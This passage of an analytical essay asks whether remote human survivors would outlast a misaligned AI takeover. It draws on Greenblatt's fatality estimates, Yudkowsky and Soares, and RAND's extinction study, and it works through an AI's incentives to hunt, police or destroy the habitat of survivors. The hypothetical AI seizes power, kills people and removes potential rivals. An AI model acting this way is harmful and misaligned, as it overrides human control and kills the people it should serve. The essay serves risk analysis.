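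*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which AI systems that run companies win a war against the people who reject their rule. The survivors live pleasant lives under the systems' control while the systems secretly build enough robots to run the economy without people. The systems then harvest the living world, including the remaining humans, for materials and fuel. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how Thompson's tax-collecting ruler could lose interest in the taxpayers.

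An AI that needs no labour may still want the land. It could use deserts for solar panels, mountains for their minerals and rivers for cooling. It would then resemble the settlers of Southern Rhodesia or the miners in the Black Hills more than a king looking for subjects. Land too poor to farm could still be suitable for machines. The AI would probably start with sites near existing roads and power lines, so remoteness might delay its arrival.

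### The threat from survivors

Survivors with rifles could not defeat such an AI, but they might build another AI that could. They would know that superintelligence is possible, and some of them may remember how to build it. On this argument, the AI would be safer killing the survivors than leaving them alone.

The usual reply is that an AI that controlled every chip factory and large power station would notice such a project long before it succeeded. How much this matters depends on very small probabilities, as two invented cases show. In both, a successful rival would reduce the AI's resources by 1 per cent, and hunting down the survivors would use a billionth of those resources.

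| Chance per year that survivors build a rival | Expected loss per year, as a share of resources | Time for the hunt to repay its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | about 5 weeks |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 trillion | 100,000 years |

An AI that plans only a few centuries ahead would hunt down remote populations in the first case but not in the second. One that expects to exist for millions of years might do so in both. Patience makes the AI gentler in Thompson's model, because a patient ruler preserves its tax base, but it also makes slow and unlikely threats worth removing. The emperor who destroyed the Zunghars was also thinking about the distant future.

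The threat to remote populations would probably be greatest soon after the AI's victory, when its control of the world was least secure. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill people than an overwhelmingly strong one, which could safely let them live under guard.

### Rival AIs

Several powerful AIs might share the world, each with its own territory. Thompson thinks this would help people who can move, because each AI would limit what it took from them to avoid losing them to a neighbour. This works only if the AIs want what people produce and don't collude, and if people can cross from one territory to another. A group hiding in a mountain valley may be unable to reach another territory and may produce nothing the AIs want.

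Competition could also make an AI lose far more by sparing people. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double in size every month, and one pauses for a month to avoid destroying the places where people live. Its rival is then twice as large, and its own share of the total has fallen from a half to a third. An AI with no rival would lose only one month out of a very long future by pausing.

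If AIs couldn't agree on how to divide land, each would have reason to use every piece of it before the others did. European governments eased similar pressure in Africa by agreeing on borders, and AIs that trusted one another to keep an agreement might do the same.

### The cost of pursuit

A state that wanted more soldiers had to recruit, feed and pay them. An AI could build more machines and use some of them to build others. If its workforce doubled every month, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months, so an operation that once needed a tenth of the workforce would need only one part in 10,000. It could therefore be misleading to judge whether pursuing remote populations is worthwhile by the share of the workforce it would need on the day of victory.

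The economist Joshua Gans points to a possible limit on this growth. A superintelligence that creates other capable AIs to gather resources faces the same problem its human designers did, because the new AIs might use the resources for their own goals. It might therefore choose not to create them. The Qing had the same problem with their Zunghar ally Amursana, who had his own goals.

Thompson assumes the superintelligence can control its subordinates. That seems likely for machines that search or stand guard, since they don't need to be very capable. Gans's argument is stronger if the AI has to delegate whole regions to systems about as capable as itself.

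### How little it might cost to spare people

An AI could also leave people alive because it cares about them slightly. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) points out that even selfish humans set aside large areas of land for conservation, and argues that keeping people happy would take almost none of a sufficiently advanced AI's resources.

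*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates what an AI would lose by keeping people alive. The loss is mainly time, which matters to an AI that wants to expand through space because the universe is expanding and some distant galaxies move out of reach every year. By this estimate, keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

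| What the AI preserves | Likely cost, as a share of its eventual resources |
|---|---|
| Earth's environment | Less than one billionth |
| People's bodies, perhaps in shelters | Less than preserving the environment |
| Only digital copies of people's minds | Perhaps one trillionth or less |

The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. A billionth of that is about $100,000, and a trillionth is about $100. People spend far more than this to protect animals that most of them will never see. If an AI had even a weak preference of this kind, it could satisfy it with a very small share of its resources.

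Greenblatt suggests that an AI might prefer to spare people because it picked up that preference in training, or because it expects somebody else, such as an alien civilisation it meets later, to reward it for doing so. Greenblatt includes "acausal" trade in the second case, where distant parties who can never communicate act on what they expect the others to want.

He also lists reasons why a weak preference might not be enough. Several AIs might be racing one another. The AI might never get round to something so unimportant to it. It might also be impatient. If it discounted the future at 5 per cent a year, as the kings in earlier examples did, a month's delay would reduce the value of its future by about 0.4 per cent, which is four million times one billionth.

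### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Greenblatt identifies three ways a takeover by misaligned AIs could kill many people. The AIs might kill people to win or keep power, the AIs' industry might make Earth uninhabitable, or the AIs might actively want people dead. He calls his notes speculative and low-effort, and the numbers below are his personal guesses, all conditional on a takeover.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of human extinction |
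|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given; 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industry has not already caused extinction. Together, the three causes give about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. This adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected death toll, bringing it to about half of the people alive at the time.

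The estimate for industry depends mostly on whether the AIs care a little. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that they do, and a 20 per cent chance that slight care would not be enough. The chance that they care slightly and that this is enough is therefore about 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He then adjusts this figure for other possibilities, including a 30 per cent chance that the AIs care a good deal.

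A reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance of slight care at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, reasoning that developers who had managed to make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have avoided a takeover. Using that figure lowers the 70 per cent to between 8 and 12 per cent. Nobody has data that could show which estimate is closer, so the total of about half should carry little weight.

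Greenblatt's estimate also covers everyone, while this section concerns survivors in remote places. Remote people might be more likely than city dwellers to survive a takeover, because an AI trying to win a war has little reason to attack them first. Industrial damage would still reach them. And if the AI has already killed billions of people to win, it probably does not care much about the survivors, although it may still care a little.

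### Why a small expense still needs a reason

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even if a powerful AI could keep everyone alive with a tiny share of its energy, that doesn't mean it probably would (*To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*). A human body needs around 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, and the Sun produces nearly 500 trillion times as much. But they say the AI would keep people alive only if it wanted this more than anything else it could do with that energy. Similarly, most people could easily afford to keep the nearest anthill supplied with sugar, but hardly anyone does.

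In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) compares a superintelligent AI to a billionaire. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Asking an AI that collects all the rest to leave Earth its share is like asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can afford it, but he won't give someone $77 just because they ask.

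The comparison is an objection to the idea that people would survive just because sparing them would take few of an AI's resources. It is a weaker objection to Greenblatt, who agrees that an AI with no motive to spare people would let them die. Arnault receives countless requests for $77 and could not grant them all, whereas the AI would face one request from the species that made it. A fairer comparison might be whether Arnault would pay $77 to avoid killing somebody. He presumably would, but only because he has human motives that a misaligned AI may lack.

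A harder problem for the optimists is that an AI could care a little about living humans and still leave them nothing. Consider a rich donor who likes the village museum but likes other causes more. If she gives a billionth of her fortune to every cause she likes, the museum gets something. If she gives each dollar to the cause she likes best, the museum gets nothing, however rich she is. An AI that allocates each piece of matter in this second way will never let a slight preference for living humans determine what it does with Earth. Greenblatt's case needs an AI more like the donor who gives something to every cause. Many people do behave this way, but that is weak evidence about AIs, whose preferences may form very differently.

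An AI could also care about humans, but the If Anyone Builds It website warns that preferences involving people would probably not turn out well for them. For instance, an AI that valued smiling humans might prefer to breed or build new ones that smiled more.

### Hunted, policed or left without a habitat

An AI that does not hunt remote survivors might still police them where they live, or destroy their habitat while using the land, water or sunlight for something else. People who say the survivors would be "not worth pursuing" usually have hunting in mind.

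| Outcome | What the AI does | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Finds and kills or captures people | Pursuit costs more than it gains |
| Policing in place | Watches people and limits what they can build or where they can go | The AI sees no threat worth watching for |
| Loss of habitat | Changes the land, air, water or sunlight for its own purposes | The AI pays to avoid the damage |

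A capable AI would watch a remote group without hunting it down if the threat from the group justified the resources needed for watching but not the much greater resources needed for hunting. British officials made a similar choice when they built forts along the North-West Frontier and left most of the tribal area unconquered.

Watching remote populations could take very little energy. If a million people survived and the AI used a 1,000-watt machine to guard each of them, the machines would need one gigawatt, about the output of one large power station. The people might be able to farm, marry and settle disputes much as before, but they could not build computers or perhaps even radios. They would no longer live in a refuge as defined here, because a stronger power would effectively rule them.

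An AI could destroy the survivors' habitat without thinking about them at all. The If Anyone Builds It website suggests that an AI might boil the oceans to cool its computers. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which warms the planet until it radiates the extra heat into space.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this could become dangerous. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI economy starts at humanity's present energy use and doubles it every year, using nuclear power or energy sent from space. (Solar panels on the ground would add less heat but take up land.)

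| Years | Heat released (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.015% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1,150 | 1% | 0.6°C |
| 9 | 9,200 | 8% | 5°C |
| 11 | 37,000 | 31% | 18°C |
| 13 | 147,000 | 123% | 57°C |

These figures leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would make the warming worse. After six years, people in a distant valley might hardly have noticed a change in the climate. Five years later, most of the planet would be too hot for them, and mountains that could keep out a Spanish column would not protect them from the heat.

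If the AI moved its industry into space, the survivors could lose their sunlight instead, because the AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Sparing Earth would then take continuing effort. The AI could leave a gap for sunlight, but according to the website, the gap would have to follow Earth round its orbit. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation that would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

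Even an AI that wanted people to survive might not preserve their refuges. In Greenblatt's view, an extremely small motive to spare people might lead it to keep them in shelters while it boiled the oceans. It would have to find people to move them there, which would look much like pursuing them. If it were content to keep only some humans alive, it might take those who were easiest to reach and leave a band hidden in a remote forest to die.

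### How hard it would be to reach everyone

Some forecasters doubt that an AI could kill everyone even if it tried. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, who thought this was perhaps the tournament's most common argument against extinction by AI.

Michael Vermeer led a RAND team that studied the question in 2025, and he describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers started from the view that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to wipe out, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Isolated communities were the main obstacle to extinction in a pandemic, because people would cut themselves off once they understood the danger.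 Even a disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could cause it
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
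- the ability to keep operating without human support, because it would have to take further action after society began to collapse

The last requirement matters most for remote survivors. An AI that depended on human engineers and electricity workers might destroy the society that kept it running before it reached the last communities. The access account would then apply to the AI much as it did to an army that ran out of food.

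However, an AI that has already defeated organised resistance and can maintain its own machines meets three of these four requirements. It no longer has to hide or rely on anyone's help, and only the objective is still in doubt. RAND's findings are therefore more reassuring about whether an AI could get this far than about what it could do afterwards.

The Existential Risk Observatory made a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI could likewise take control first and decide about the survivors later. A commenter defending the article adds that such an AI would be in no hurry, since it could have billions of years.

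The Dutch case supports the point about surrender but provides little evidence about refuges, because the Dutch government could surrender on behalf of the country. Scattered groups would have no common leader to surrender for them, and some might not know the war was over. An AI might control everything that mattered to it and still leave such people outside its rule for a long time. Whether they stayed outside would depend on whether the AI ever had a reason to extend its rule to them.

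Vermeer also writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, but Greenblatt thinks industry is the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover, even if no AI aims to kill anyone. RAND's team examined threats that exist today, while Greenblatt has in mind an industry that grows until it transforms the planet. Such an industry is probably the greater danger to remote survivors, because being dispersed helps against a weapon but not against a change in the whole planet's climate.

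### Which historical findings carry over

Much of the historical protection came from the limits of soldiers, officials and pack animals. Machines would need power and spare parts, and slopes and forests would still obstruct them, but they would not catch malaria or need to return home for the harvest. If an AI could build plenty of machines, difficulty of access would protect remote populations mainly in the first months or years after its victory, when vehicles and robots would be scarce and it would have more urgent uses for them.

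Herbst's reasoning about population density changes even more, because an AI that doesn't want taxes has no use for taxpayers or an administration. It would weigh the value of the land against the resources needed to use it, and the number of inhabitants would matter only if they could cause trouble or if the AI cared about them. Poor, sparsely populated land that a king would have ignored could be at least as attractive as a rich farming district, since fewer people would be in the way.

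Local self-government protected people partly because rulers needed somebody to collect taxes and enforce orders. An AI that only wanted the survivors' land would not need a chief, so the lack of one would not hinder it. But scattered groups could still face the Mahsuds' difficulty in restraining their own raiders. If an AI offered to leave people alone as long as nobody tried to build a rival, these groups would have no way to guarantee that everyone would comply. The AI might then treat all of them as a possible threat because of what one group did.

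States often went after refuges whose people raided their neighbours, and an AI would probably do the same to survivors who sabotaged its power lines. Staying quiet would remove that reason to go after them, but it would not protect them if the AI had a use for their land, just as Sayhueque's peace treaty did not keep the Argentine army out of northern Patagonia.

The cases of gold, rubber and oil apply most directly to a capable AI. States and companies entered many refuges within a few years of wanting something there, even if they had shown no interest in the inhabitants before. But these resources occur only in some places, and most refuges held nothing that anyone wanted badly. An AI that could use ordinary rock, water and sunlight might value almost any place, so a lack of valuable resources would protect far fewer refuges.

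The remaining possibility is that a stronger power chooses to protect remote populations. India could land on North Sentinel Island at any time but chooses not to. On Yanomami land, protection depended on who won elections. An AI's goals might be more stable than an electorate's, and its protection could then last much longer. But if it stopped protecting people, they would have no election, court or foreign government through which to reverse that decision.
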